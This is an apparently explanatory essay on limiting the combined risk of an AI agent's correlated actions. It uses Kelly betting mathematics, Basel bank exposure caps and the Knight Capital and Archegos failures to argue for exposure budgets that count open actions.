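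Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a week. In an ordinary week, each has an independent 1% chance of failing. In one week out of a hundred, on average, a shared event raises that chance to 50%. The owner again has a 59% chance of a year without a bad week, and that year's records would show a correlation close to zero and a spread of about one failure in the weekly totals. Over the long run, the correlation between two actions in the same week is about 0.16 and the spread is about five failures. Ten years of records would almost certainly include at least one bad week, but by then the owner would probably have replaced the model, the tools and most of the tasks.

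More data from ordinary work does not fully solve the problem, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the actions fail together. Suppose three actions each fail half the time. The first two are independent, and the third fails exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Every pair has a correlation of zero, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would if they were fully independent.

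In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that real models all failed together more often than the correlations between pairs of them predicted. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted only about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and most owners of agents will have far fewer joint failures to learn from.

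An owner can create the trigger in a test environment before a disaster happens, much as AgentDojo does with planted instructions, and count how many agents act on it. Such a test can show how much would go wrong together if the event happened. The owner still has to guess how often the event will happen, and can test only the triggers that somebody has thought of.

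## What the Kelly rule says about several bets at once

An owner who suspects that an agent's actions may fail together still has to decide how much the agent may put at risk. Gamblers and investors face a similar problem when they hold several bets at once. Their best-known answer is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. It gives the share of wealth, called the Kelly fraction, to stake on a favourable bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. A bettor who calculates this fraction separately for each bet, much as a per-action gate checks each action separately, can stake so much in total that wealth shrinks even though every bet is favourable.

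### One bet

Suppose a bet wins b dollars for each dollar staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake. If the average profit is positive, staking everything every time gives the highest average wealth. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) points out that it also makes ruin almost certain. A single loss leaves nothing, and the chance of winning n bets in a row is pⁿ, which falls toward zero as n grows. The average stays high only because an unbroken winning streak, though very unlikely, would produce an enormous fortune.

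Kelly maximised the growth rate instead. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of current wealth multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so over many bets the growth per bet settles at the average logarithm:

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the best stake, a small change in f makes no difference to growth, which means that

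pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction:

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

With a 60% chance of winning at even odds (b = 1), the bettor should stake 20% of wealth. Wealth then grows by about 2% a bet.

A simpler formula works when the stakes and the edge are small. Let m be the edge, meaning the average profit per dollar staked, and let s² be the variance of that profit. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − ½x², so

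g(f) ≈ f m − ½ f² s².

The first term is the average gain. The second is the reduction in growth from variability, which occurs because a loss and a gain of the same percentage don't cancel out. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original wealth. Doubling the stake doubles the average gain but quadruples this reduction. Growth is highest at f = m/s², where the reduction is half the average gain. At twice that stake, the two are equal and growth is zero.

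Thorp's example is a coin that wins 53% of the time at even odds. The Kelly stake, which maximises growth, is 6% of wealth. Growth falls to zero at a stake of 11.97%, and above that the bettor's wealth almost surely shrinks towards nothing, even though every flip is in the bettor's favour. Staking too little does much less harm, since half the Kelly stake still gives three-quarters of the maximum growth.

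### Several bets at the same time

Suppose a bettor has five bets open at once, each with a 60% chance of winning at even odds. Under the single-bet rule, the bettor stakes 20% of their wealth on each, and so stakes everything. The chance of losing all five bets and going bankrupt in the first round is about 1% if the bets are independent, but 40% if one event decides them all.

With two independent bets of f each, wealth is multiplied by 1 + 2f if both win and by 1 − 2f if both lose, and it stays the same if they split. Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang (2008), in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game*, show that the best stake on each is then

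f = (2p − 1)/(4p² − 4p + 2),

or 19.2% when p = 0.6. That is only slightly below the 20% for a single bet. Two perfectly correlated bets, on the other hand, are really one bet under two names, so the bettor should divide the 20% between them and stake 10% on each. Byrnes and Barnett (2018), in *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets*, derive the same halving for two identical stocks whose prices always move together.

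The gap widens as the number of bets grows. For five independent bets, a numerical solution gives a stake of about 16.5% each, or 83% of wealth in total, and wealth grows by about 9% a round. For five perfectly correlated bets, the right stake is 4% each, or 20% in total, and growth is still only 2%. A bettor who doesn't know which case applies can't find out by examining each bet separately, and so can't tell whether staking 83% in total is ideal or disastrous.

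### The overstaking factor

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Take n bets with the same edge m, the same variance s² and the same correlation r between every pair, and put a fraction f of wealth on each. The average gain is n f m. The variance comes from the formula given earlier for n correlated risks, multiplied by f². Growth is therefore approximately

n f m − ½ f² s² n(1 + (n − 1) r).

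This is highest when f = m / (s²(1 + (n − 1) r)). A bettor who sizes each bet alone uses f = m/s², which is too much by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) r.

Putting the separately chosen stake back into the growth formula gives

(m²/2s²) × n(1 − (n − 1) r).

The part in front, m²/2s², is the growth from one bet by itself. The rest reaches zero when (n − 1) r = 1, so separately sized bets stop producing any growth at

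n = 1 + 1/r.

The numbers below are for a correlation of 0.1, which many people would consider low. Growth is shown as a multiple of the growth from a single bet.

| Bets open at once | Overstaking factor | Growth if sized separately | Growth if sized together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
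| 11 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 2.9 | −18.0 | 6.9 |

When each bet is sized separately, growth is highest with five or six bets. A seventh bet lowers growth, an eleventh reduces it to zero, and from the twelfth onwards wealth shrinks. Yet every bet has a positive edge and the stake that would be ideal if it were the only one. A gate that checked only each bet's edge and stake would therefore still approve the twelfth.

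The threshold falls quickly as the correlation r rises. Growth disappears at 101 separately sized bets when r is 0.01, but at only three when r is 0.5.

Sizing all the bets together assumes that the bettor can still adjust the earlier ones, which a gate usually cannot do with actions it has already let through. Suppose instead that the bets arrive one at a time and stay open, and that only the newest can be sized. If the open stakes already total F, a new stake f adds its own variance, f²s², plus 2rFf s² for its correlation with the others. Growth is then highest when the new stake is

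f = m/s² − rF.

So the right stake is what the bet would get by itself, minus r times the total already staked on open bets. A gate could apply this rule knowing only that total and how closely the earlier bets are correlated with the new one. With r = 0.1, each stake is 90% of the one before, and the total never exceeds ten times the first stake. After twelve bets, growth is 4.8 times that of a single bet. That is less than the 5.7 times from sizing them all together, but sizing each alone would produce a loss.

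### The effective number

When the bettor sizes n correlated bets together, the total stake equals the stake on a single bet multiplied by

n / (1 + (n − 1) r).

The effective number of bets is the number of independent bets that would carry the same risk as a set of correlated ones. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008) derive it in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* by comparing the variance of a correlated portfolio with that of an uncorrelated one. They then show that the Kelly rule leads to the same expression when stakes are small.

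The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many bets the bettor adds. With a correlation of 0.1, twelve bets count as 5.7 independent ones, and a thousand count as 9.9. If the bets fall into separate groups, the effective numbers of the groups add. The hundred actions that relied on ten price lists therefore have an effective number of ten, one for each list.

Real investments can be much less diverse than they look. Between 2004 and 2007, the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones index had an average correlation of 0.32, which by this formula makes them equivalent to about 2.9 independent stocks. The number also changes over time. Medo, Yeung and Zhang calculated it for twenty of those companies over one-year periods from 1973 to 2008, using the full set of correlations. It reached almost seven in 1994 but was as low as two around the stock market crash of October 1987. An investor who relied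 on correlations from a calm year would have been much less protected in a crash than they expected.

An owner who has to guess r should therefore guess high. Medo, Yeung and Zhang tested wrong guesses on bets with a 55% chance of winning at even odds and a true correlation of 0.2. Underestimating the correlation cut growth sharply, and a bettor who assumed zero could lose money over time. Overestimating it by a similar amount reduced growth only slightly.

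The difference follows from the growth formula, in which a bettor who stakes x times the right amount grows wealth at 2x − x² times the best possible rate. Staking half the right amount gives 75% of the best rate, staking double gives no growth, and staking triple makes wealth shrink three times as fast as it could have grown.

### Settled and open bets

These corrections are unnecessary if each bet settles before the next one begins. Each bet then adds ln(1 + fR) to the logarithm of wealth, where f is the fraction of wealth staked and R is the profit per dollar staked. Each term contains only that bet's stake, so the bettor can choose each stake separately. Thorp gives this result for independent bets whose chances of winning differ.

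The bettor's current wealth reflects the results of earlier bets. Someone who stakes 20% of $100 and loses will stake 20% of the remaining $80 next time, or $16. Earlier results may also change the estimated chance of winning the next bet, but the single-bet rule still applies once the bettor has updated that estimate.

Open bets are different because current wealth doesn't yet reflect whether they will win or lose. Having several bets open at once reduces growth by an amount that depends mostly on their correlation. Two 60% bets at even odds, placed one after the other, produce growth of 4.03% for the pair. If the bettor has to place them at the same time, the best possible growth is 3.95% if they are independent and 2.01% if they are perfectly correlated.

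A bettor who places several bets at once cannot base the size of one on the result of another. *Optimal Betting Strategies for Simultaneous Games* shows this by considering bookmakers who accept multibets, which pay out on combinations of results. If the payouts multiply, a Kelly bettor can use multibets to end up with exactly the same money as by betting on the games in sequence.

When bets are correlated, waiting for the result of one also provides information about the rest. In the stock-ordering example, all twenty orders come from the same spreadsheet, so the first is a good test of the others. If the spreadsheet is faulty, placing all twenty orders at once costs the shop $6,000. If the agent places one order and waits for someone to confirm that the quantity was right, the shop loses $300.

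Waiting also has drawbacks, because late orders may lose sales and someone has to take time to confirm results. *At What Frequency Should the Kelly Bettor Bet?* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2018) studies a related trade-off, in which the bettor leaves the stake and any winnings at risk for several coin flips before choosing a new stake. For a coin that wins 60% of the time, the paper's formula gives growth of 2.0% a flip if the bettor adjusts the stake after every flip, but 1.5% if the bettor adjusts it after every second flip. With a charge of 10% of the stake for each adjustment, however, adjusting after every second flip was best.

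### Why exact answers are hard to compute

The growth formula for n bets is an approximation for small stakes. An exact answer requires the bettor to consider all 2^n combinations of wins and losses. Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang found no closed formula for five or more bets, even when the bets are identical and independent.

Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, put the practical limit of listing every combination of outcomes at about 24 bets, which have nearly 17 million combinations. For independent bets, they found a much faster method that rewrites the logarithm of wealth as an integral of exponentials. The average of the exponential of a sum of independent terms is the product of the averages of their exponentials, so the computer can handle each bet separately and multiply the results. The work then grows in proportion to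 the number of bets instead of doubling with each extra bet.

On problems with ten bets, this method's growth rates matched those from the full list of combinations to better than one part in two million. Tepelyan and Lam then used it on problems with up to 200 bets. For larger problems, they showed how to solve a smaller set of bets and calculate how much growth the solution could be missing.

They leave correlated bets, the case that matters most for agents, to future work. Their method may extend to correlation that comes from a few known causes. For example, if orders are independent once we know whether the price list is right, a program could calculate separately for a right list and a wrong one, then weight each result by how likely that case is. With many overlapping causes, the number of cases would again grow too fast.

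When stakes are small, an owner can use approximations that need only the average profits, variances and correlations. Byrnes and Barnett reduce the problem to one linear equation per investment, and a computer can quickly solve the equations for hundreds of investments. It is harder to know which correlations to use.

### Limiting the chance of a large fall

Even a correctly calculated Kelly stake can produce alarming losses along the way, so bettors often stake a fixed share of it, such as half. In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) instead maximise growth while limiting the chance of a drawdown that the bettor wants to avoid. They define a drawdown as a fall below starting wealth.

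Let α be the share of starting wealth that the bettor wants to stay above, and β the acceptable chance of ever falling below it. Let X be the factor by which one round of betting multiplies wealth, counting all the bets in that round together. If the rounds are independent and alike, the chance of ever falling below α is less than β whenever

the average of X^(−λ) is at most 1, where λ = ln β / ln α.

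To see why, consider w^(−λ), where w is current wealth as a multiple of starting wealth. This quantity starts at 1 and rises when wealth falls. Under the condition, its expected value after the next round is never higher than its current value. If wealth drops below α, the quantity rises above α^(−λ), which equals 1/β. Because the quantity is positive, starts at 1 and is never expected to rise, the probability that it ever gets that high is at most β.

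A bettor who wants at most a 10% chance of ever losing 30% sets α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, so λ is about 6.5. For the 60% bet at even odds, the condition cuts the stake from 20% to about 5.4% and growth from 2.0% to 0.9%. At the full 20%, the condition holds only for λ up to 1, which guarantees only that the chance of ever losing half is below 50%.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, in 10,000 simulations of 100 rounds each. Under the full Kelly rule, growth was 0.062 a round, but wealth fell by more than 30% in 39.7% of the runs. With the constraint, growth was 0.043 a round, and wealth fell that far in 7.3% of the runs. Loosening the constraint until the actual risk of such a fall was about 10% gave growth of 0.047. Scaling down the full Kelly bets to the same risk gave about 0.035. In a second example, scaling down worked essentially as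 well as the constrained method.

This version is closer to what an overseer wants, because the owner states a loss and an acceptable chance of it. It also accounts for correlation, since X depends on all the open bets at once. But the guarantee depends on the assumed joint probabilities being accurate. If the owner leaves out the chance that a shared price list is wrong, the condition may hold in the calculation even though the real risk is much higher.

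### What changes when the bettor is an agent's owner

The Kelly rule needs a figure for wealth. If an agent spends a small shop's cash, that cash is a reasonable choice. Many owners, though, will have only a loss they will tolerate, such as $2,000 a week. This tolerance is a poor substitute for wealth because the rule uses a logarithm that makes losing everything infinitely bad, while the owner has already accepted that the $2,000 may be lost. A bettor's winnings also increase the next stake, but twenty good orders do not necessarily raise next week's tolerance.

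There is less reason to use the logarithm if gains and losses add up instead of compounding. The experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* compared people's choices in the two settings. People chose much as a logarithmic bettor would when wealth compounded, and came close to maximising the plain average when gains added up. Each strategy makes wealth grow fastest over time in its setting.

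Most agents also risk much less on each action than a Kelly bettor would. If every stake is a share c of the single-bet Kelly fraction, growth reaches zero at

n = 1 + (2/c − 1)/r.

With r = 0.1, staking half the Kelly fraction raises the threshold from 11 bets to 31, and staking a tenth raises it to 191. An owner can therefore have more actions open before reaching the threshold if each one is small, and a large company whose agent issues small refunds may never get near it. But an agent can take 191 actions quickly, and if their results take weeks to arrive, they may all be open at once.

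A more serious problem is that owners seldom know the edge. Suppose a good order earns the shop $30 and a mistaken one costs $300. If 1 order in 20 is mistaken, the Kelly rule allows the shop to put 45% of its wealth at risk on a single order. If 1 in 10 is mistaken, the shop loses money on average and shouldn't place the order. When gains are small and losses are large but rare, as they often are for routine work, a modest error in the estimated failure rate can change the answer from a large bet to no bet.

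Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang calculated that a bettor who has to estimate the chance of winning from the last L results loses growth of roughly 1/(2L) per bet. For a coin that wins 52% of the time, the bettor needs at least 438 past results before Kelly betting becomes profitable, and for a 51% coin at least 1,761. These figures assume that the odds stay fixed, but they may shift if the owner changes the model or the tasks.

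However, neither the overstaking factor nor the threshold of 1 + 1/r depends on the edge. An owner who doesn't know how much to risk on one action can therefore still work out that, if twenty such actions are open together with a correlation of 0.1, each should carry about a third of the risk that would be right for one alone.

Many harms do not fit naturally into the Kelly calculation. If an agent leaks customers' medical records, later profits do not make the records private again, and most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the bet. An owner could put a price on each record, but the result would then depend mainly on that price. The mathematics of variance still applies to any harm an owner can count. If each of 100 messages might expose one customer, the number of customers exposed varies more when the messages share a flaw, and by the same factor as a financial loss would.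 But there may be no corresponding gain to weigh against that risk, so an owner cannot use the Kelly rule to decide how much of it to accept.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the Kelly rule was wrong for most investors, including in a 1971 article reprinted as Samuelson (2011), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*. He accepted that over a long enough period, a Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer than someone who follows a different rule. But he denied that this makes the rule best for everyone, because people also care about how bad the unlikely outcomes are. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which gives the value a person places on each level of wealth. The Kelly rule maximises average utility if utility is the logarithm of wealth. Samuelson showed that for the other members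 of a standard family of utility functions, in which utility is proportional to a power of wealth, the rule is never optimal and a longer horizon does not make it a good approximation.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends the rule but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. It describes 1,000 simulated bettors who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, with an average profit of 14% on every dollar staked. At the full Kelly stake, 166 bettors finished with more than 100 times their starting money, but 130 failed to finish ahead, and the worst result was $18. At half the Kelly stake, only one bettor finished with that much, 46 failed to finish ahead, and the worst result was $145. Which set of results is better depends on how much the bettor minds losing.

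Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* why the disagreement doesn't fade with time. Over a long period, the share of good and bad years will almost certainly be close to what an investor expects, and Kelly's rule is the best plan for that typical case. An investor more cautious than the logarithm implies should plan instead for an unusually bad run, and a bolder one for an unusually good run. Such runs become less likely as the period gets longer, but their effect on final wealth grows fast enough that they still determine the best plan for these investors.

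Samuelson's objection therefore undermines the Kelly fraction as advice on how much to stake. It has much less effect on the results about correlation. Suppose an owner has one of Samuelson's power utilities, and let A measure the owner's caution, with A = 1 for the logarithm and higher values for more cautious people. For small bets, the value of n correlated bets to this owner is approximately

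n f m − ½ A f² s² n(1 + (n − 1) r).

The only change is that A multiplies the penalty for variability. The right stake on a single bet is now m/(A s²), so an owner with A = 2 stakes half as much as a Kelly bettor. But an owner who sizes each bet separately still stakes too much by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) r, and the benefit still falls to zero at n = 1 + 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, twelve bets sized this way would still produce some growth in wealth for the owner with A = 2, but that owner would prefer to have made none of them.

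So the overstaking factor, the threshold and the advice to guess high on correlation hold for owners with quite different attitudes to risk, as long as they dislike variability and the stakes are small. An owner can use them without adopting the Kelly fraction. An owner with a hard limit on losses must still cap how much can depend on any one cause, as banks cap their exposure to their largest borrowers.

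## How banks and brokers limit concentrated exposure

A bank approves its loans one at a time, much as a gate approves an agent's actions. A loan officer checks the borrower's income, debts and collateral, and most loans that pass are sound. But a bank that makes a hundred such loans to one property group could fail if the group does. Banks therefore also add up each borrower's loans and compare the total with a limit tied to the bank's capital.

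### One total for each borrower

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on minimum standards for international banks, issued the current version of this limit in 2014. It took effect in 2019, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Large exposures standard* (2022).

Under the Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, a bank adds up its exposures to each counterparty, meaning anyone who owes or might later owe it money. The total covers loans, bonds and guarantees, and part of any sum the bank has promised to lend but not yet paid out. The Committee's *Exposure measurement* requires a bank to combine its traders' positions in a company with its ordinary loans to that company, so two departments cannot each use up the full limit.

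The bank then compares the total with its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures* (Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl, 2023) explains that Tier 1 capital can absorb losses while the bank stays in business. Other regulatory capital, mainly debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts, absorbs them only once the bank is no longer viable.

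A bank must report its total exposure to any counterparty or group of connected counterparties when that total reaches 10% of its Tier 1 capital. It must also report its 20 largest exposures, whatever their size. No total may exceed 25% of Tier 1 capital at any time. The limit is 15% for exposures between the largest global banks, because the failure of one could spread to the rest. A bank that breaches a limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly.

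Suppose a bank has $1 billion of Tier 1 capital and has made eight loans of $30 million each to a shipping company. A ninth loan might be just as sound as the others, but it would bring the total to $270 million, above the $250 million limit. The bank can lend the company only another $10 million.

If another firm guarantees a loan, the bank may deduct the guaranteed amount from its exposure to the borrower, but it must add the same amount to its exposure to the guarantor. An agent's owner could treat refunds the same way. In the stock-ordering example, the supplier's promise to refund $700 an order reduces the exposure on twenty orders from $20,000 to $6,000, but the other $14,000 depends on the supplier keeping its promise.

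### Why the cap is so simple

Banks must hold more capital against riskier loans, but the minimum requirements assume that a bank's portfolio consists of countless tiny loans. The economist Michael Gordy showed that, under this idealised assumption, a bank can set capital for each loan separately. Because real banks have some very large borrowers, the Basel Committee added the cap as a backstop. It applies regardless of how risky the loans are, and is meant to keep the sudden failure of any one borrower or linked group from endangering the bank's survival.

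The cap does not depend on an estimate of how likely the borrower is to fail. For traders' positions, the bank must assume that it would recover nothing. The cap therefore protects a bank that badly underestimates a borrower's risk, but it also forces the bank to turn away some business with safe borrowers.

A bank can comply with the cap and still lose all its Tier 1 capital if it lends 25% of that capital to each of four unrelated borrowers, all four fail, and it recovers nothing. The cap also does not cover concentration in one region or industry, which supervisors handle separately. A bank that lends modest amounts to forty independent builders in one city could comply with the cap and still fail in a local property slump.

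A comparable rule for an agent's owner would cap how much can depend on any one price list, supplier or instruction, however reliable it seems. The owner would still need a limit on the total, because several of these could fail in the same week.

### Which borrowers count as one

A property group could avoid a cap on each borrower by borrowing through twenty subsidiaries, so the Basel standard treats connected counterparties as one borrower. Two borrowers are connected if one controls the other. Banks must assume control when one holds more than half of the other's voting rights. Borrowers are also connected if financial trouble at one would probably leave the other unable to repay.

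The standard lists seven signs of such economic dependence. For example, a landlord may depend on one tenant for most of its income, a manufacturer may sell much of its output to a customer it could not easily replace, or two borrowers may plan to repay from the same source.

Banks must also look for outside parties shared by several investments. If one manager runs several funds, the bank may have to add up its investments in all of them, because misconduct by the manager could damage every fund. When an investment depends on more than one such party, the bank assigns the exposure to each. If a bank cannot identify the assets underlying a sizeable investment, it must assign the investment to an imaginary "unknown client". All such investments share one limit, so a bank cannot avoid the limit by failing to investigate.

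Deciding which borrowers are connected is difficult. Pozdyshev and colleagues interviewed ten supervisory authorities, and some described borrowers that one bank had grouped together and other banks had not. The criteria leave room for interpretation, and banks differ in how they combine exposures. The European Banking Authority has expanded the list of signs of a connection from seven to eleven and added worked scenarios, but supervisors still decide many cases individually.

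A bank that wants to treat apparently connected borrowers as separate has to convince its supervisor. But the supervisor relies largely on information from the bank, and most of the authorities said they had limited capacity to challenge a bank's groupings.

Banks can also miss the combined risk of smaller loans. Because a thorough search for economic links is expensive, the standard expects one only when a bank's exposure to a single counterparty exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. Suppose the bank with $1 billion of capital lends $40 million to each of seven businesses that all depend on the same factory. Each loan is only 4% of its capital, so none triggers the search, but together they come to 28%. Similarly, if reviewers closely check only an agent's large actions, they can miss the combined exposure from smaller, related ones.

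An agent's owner can group actions by what could make them fail together, then apply much of the Basel method. An order that relies on both a price list and a currency feed should count in full towards the limit for each. Actions whose sources nobody can trace should share one limit, as a bank's exposures to unknown clients do.

A mistaken assumption is harder to identify than a company, which has a name, owners and published accounts. The agent's software has to record which files, instructions and earlier results each action used, and even then an assumption the model made without stating it may not appear in any record.

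Another difficulty is that the Basel rule treats borrowers as either connected or not. If all of an owner's agents run on one model, a strict reading would put all their actions in a single group. The group limit would then be the same as a limit on the total, and would not distinguish closely related actions from loosely related ones. The owner needs a measure that allows for degrees of connection.

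### How much one more position adds

Portfolio managers use a measure called marginal contribution to risk, which is how much a new position raises the risk of the whole portfolio, given what the portfolio already holds.

Suppose an investor holds one position and is considering another. If their standard deviations are a and b and their correlation is r, the standard deviation of the two together is

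√(a² + b² + 2rab).

Let each position have a standard deviation of $100 by itself. The second position then adds the following amounts.

| Correlation between the two | Standard deviation of both | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $141 | $41 |
| 0.5 | $173 | $73 |
| 1 | $200 | $100 |

A reviewer who looks only at the second position finds a risk of $100 in all three cases. Correlation matters more when the existing position is larger. If the existing position has a standard deviation of $900, the new one adds about $6 at a correlation of 0, $54 at 0.5 and $100 at 1. For a small addition to a large portfolio, the added risk is roughly the new position's standard deviation times its correlation with the rest of the portfolio.

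An owner could charge each of an agent's actions for the risk it adds in this way. The charges would sum to the total risk, because each is the difference between the total before and after the action. But the owner would have to recalculate them when an action settles. If two independent positions each carry $100 of risk, the owner would charge $100 for the first and $41 for the second. If the first then closes and the owner only removes its charge, the account shows $41 of risk when the remaining position carries $100.

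Investors can estimate correlations from years of daily prices. Emails and file deletions have no such history, so an agent's owner may have to assume a cautiously high correlation for each group of actions that share a cause, and count nearly all of each action's exposure toward the total.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The standard deviation measures ordinary variation, but an owner may care more about the worst outcomes. One common measure of these is value-at-risk, the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability, such as 95%. Another is expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond that level, which in this example are the worst 5%.

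Value-at-risk can make a combined portfolio look riskier than the sum of its parts. Suppose a bank has two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing $100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing. Each loan's 95% value-at-risk is zero. The chance that neither loan fails is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. That is below 95%, so the pair's 95% value-at-risk is $100.

Expected shortfall gives a more sensible answer. For one loan, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which it loses $100 and 1% in which it loses nothing, for an average loss of $80. For two independent loans, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is about $103, well below the $160 total from measuring each loan separately.

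If one event would instead make both loans fail, the pair has a 4% chance of losing $200, so its value-at-risk is zero, but its expected shortfall is $160. A gate that charged each new loan for the value-at-risk it added would charge $100 for the independent loan and nothing for the one that would fail with the first. If the gate used expected shortfall, it would charge about $23 for the independent loan and $80 for the other.

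The expected shortfall of two loans held together is never more than the sum of their separate expected shortfalls. At the 5% level, a portfolio's expected shortfall is its average loss in its worst 5% of cases. Each loan's average loss in those cases cannot exceed its average loss in its own worst 5%. Adding the two loans' averages in the portfolio's worst cases gives the portfolio's expected shortfall, which therefore cannot exceed the sum of the separate figures. This argument does not work for value-at-risk, which marks only where the worst cases begin and ignores how bad they are.

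The hundred actions from the earlier example, each with a 1% chance of losing one unit, show how much the choice can matter.

| How the 100 actions can fail | 95% value-at-risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 3.4 |
| In ten groups of ten | 10 | 10.9 |
| All together | 0 | 20 |

An owner who used 95% value-at-risk would rate the hundred actions that depend on a single price list as the safest of the three arrangements. A stricter level helps only if an error is likely enough to affect the result at that level. At 99.5%, value-at-risk for the single list is 100, but it would be zero again if the chance of an error were 1 in 1,000.

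Both measures leave out events nobody has thought of. The Basel cap avoids this problem for a single borrower because the bank does not have to estimate how likely the borrower is to fail.

### Knight Capital and the check before the order

A limit on total exposure also has to take effect before the next action, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded when computers began trading faster than people could watch. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total, although each is worth only $6,000.

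The SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The rule requires brokers to reject apparent duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. Brokers must also set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and reject any order that would take the total past a threshold. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange and relied on those customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

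Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, did not have an effective limit of this kind. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's automated router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, and some of that morning's orders activated old code still on that server. The old code used to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the function that counted the filled shares, so the server kept sending orders.

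In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, averaging about 100 shares each. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades, but had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. That morning, the firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2 million every second. Some trading groups also had limits, but these did not count unfilled orders. The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

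Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. While the router kept trading, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight's purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion but differed by only about $350 million. A limit on the difference would have missed most of the exposure, because they were in different companies and Knight could lose on both. An agent's owner should be similarly careful about counting one action as offsetting another. Cancelling an order removes the exposure that order created, but selling one product does not offset a mistaken purchase of another.

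Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule.

The equivalent for agents is an exposure budget. Its running total should include actions still in progress, and the agent should not be able to change the total or the limit.

A broker can calculate the value of an order from the number of shares and the market price. When an agent asks to delete a folder or email a thousand customers, someone has to estimate the cost of a mistake without a market price. If the estimate is far too low, the software can apply the limit correctly and still allow more risk than the owner would accept.

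### Archegos and the missing total

A broker can limit only the exposure it knows about. Archegos Capital Management, which invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune, spread its positions across several brokers, and none of them could calculate the firm's total exposure from their own records.

Archegos mostly used total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client if a share price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the shares itself to cover what it might owe, and takes a deposit from the client, called margin, in case the client defaults. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Archegos had these swaps with about a dozen banks and brokers. Each could see the positions it had financed but had little or no information about Archegos's positions elsewhere, so it relied on what Archegos chose to reveal. The SEC alleges that Archegos deliberately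 misled many of them.

The market value of Archegos's positions grew from about $10 billion in March 2020 to more than $160 billion a year later. By then, its positions in the media company ViacomCBS were equivalent to more than half of the company's shares.

The overlap made each broker's position more dangerous. A broker holding 5% of a company's shares might expect to sell them over a few days without moving the price much. If ten brokers each hold 5% for the same client and the client fails, half the company may come up for sale at once. Each broker would then recover much less than it had calculated from its own position alone.

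In late March 2021, prices fell and Archegos could not pay the extra margin its brokers demanded. On 25 March, it told them it had positions worth $120 billion and only $9–10 billion of its own money left, according to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

Missing information was part of the problem at Credit Suisse, but its credit staff did know that Archegos held the same concentrated positions at other banks. One analyst worried that Archegos might have to sell if those banks raised their margin requirements.

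Archegos had also exceeded the bank's own limits months before the collapse. The bank's measure of potential exposure, which like value-at-risk ignored the worst 5% of outcomes, was nearly $530 million in August 2020, against a limit of $20 million. Staff discounted the figure because they distrusted a recent change in the calculation. A separate stress test in July had shown a possible loss of $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. The bank switched to a milder test, which Archegos also failed, and later doubled the limit. In the two weeks before the collapse, it paid $2.4 billion of surplus margin back to Archegos.

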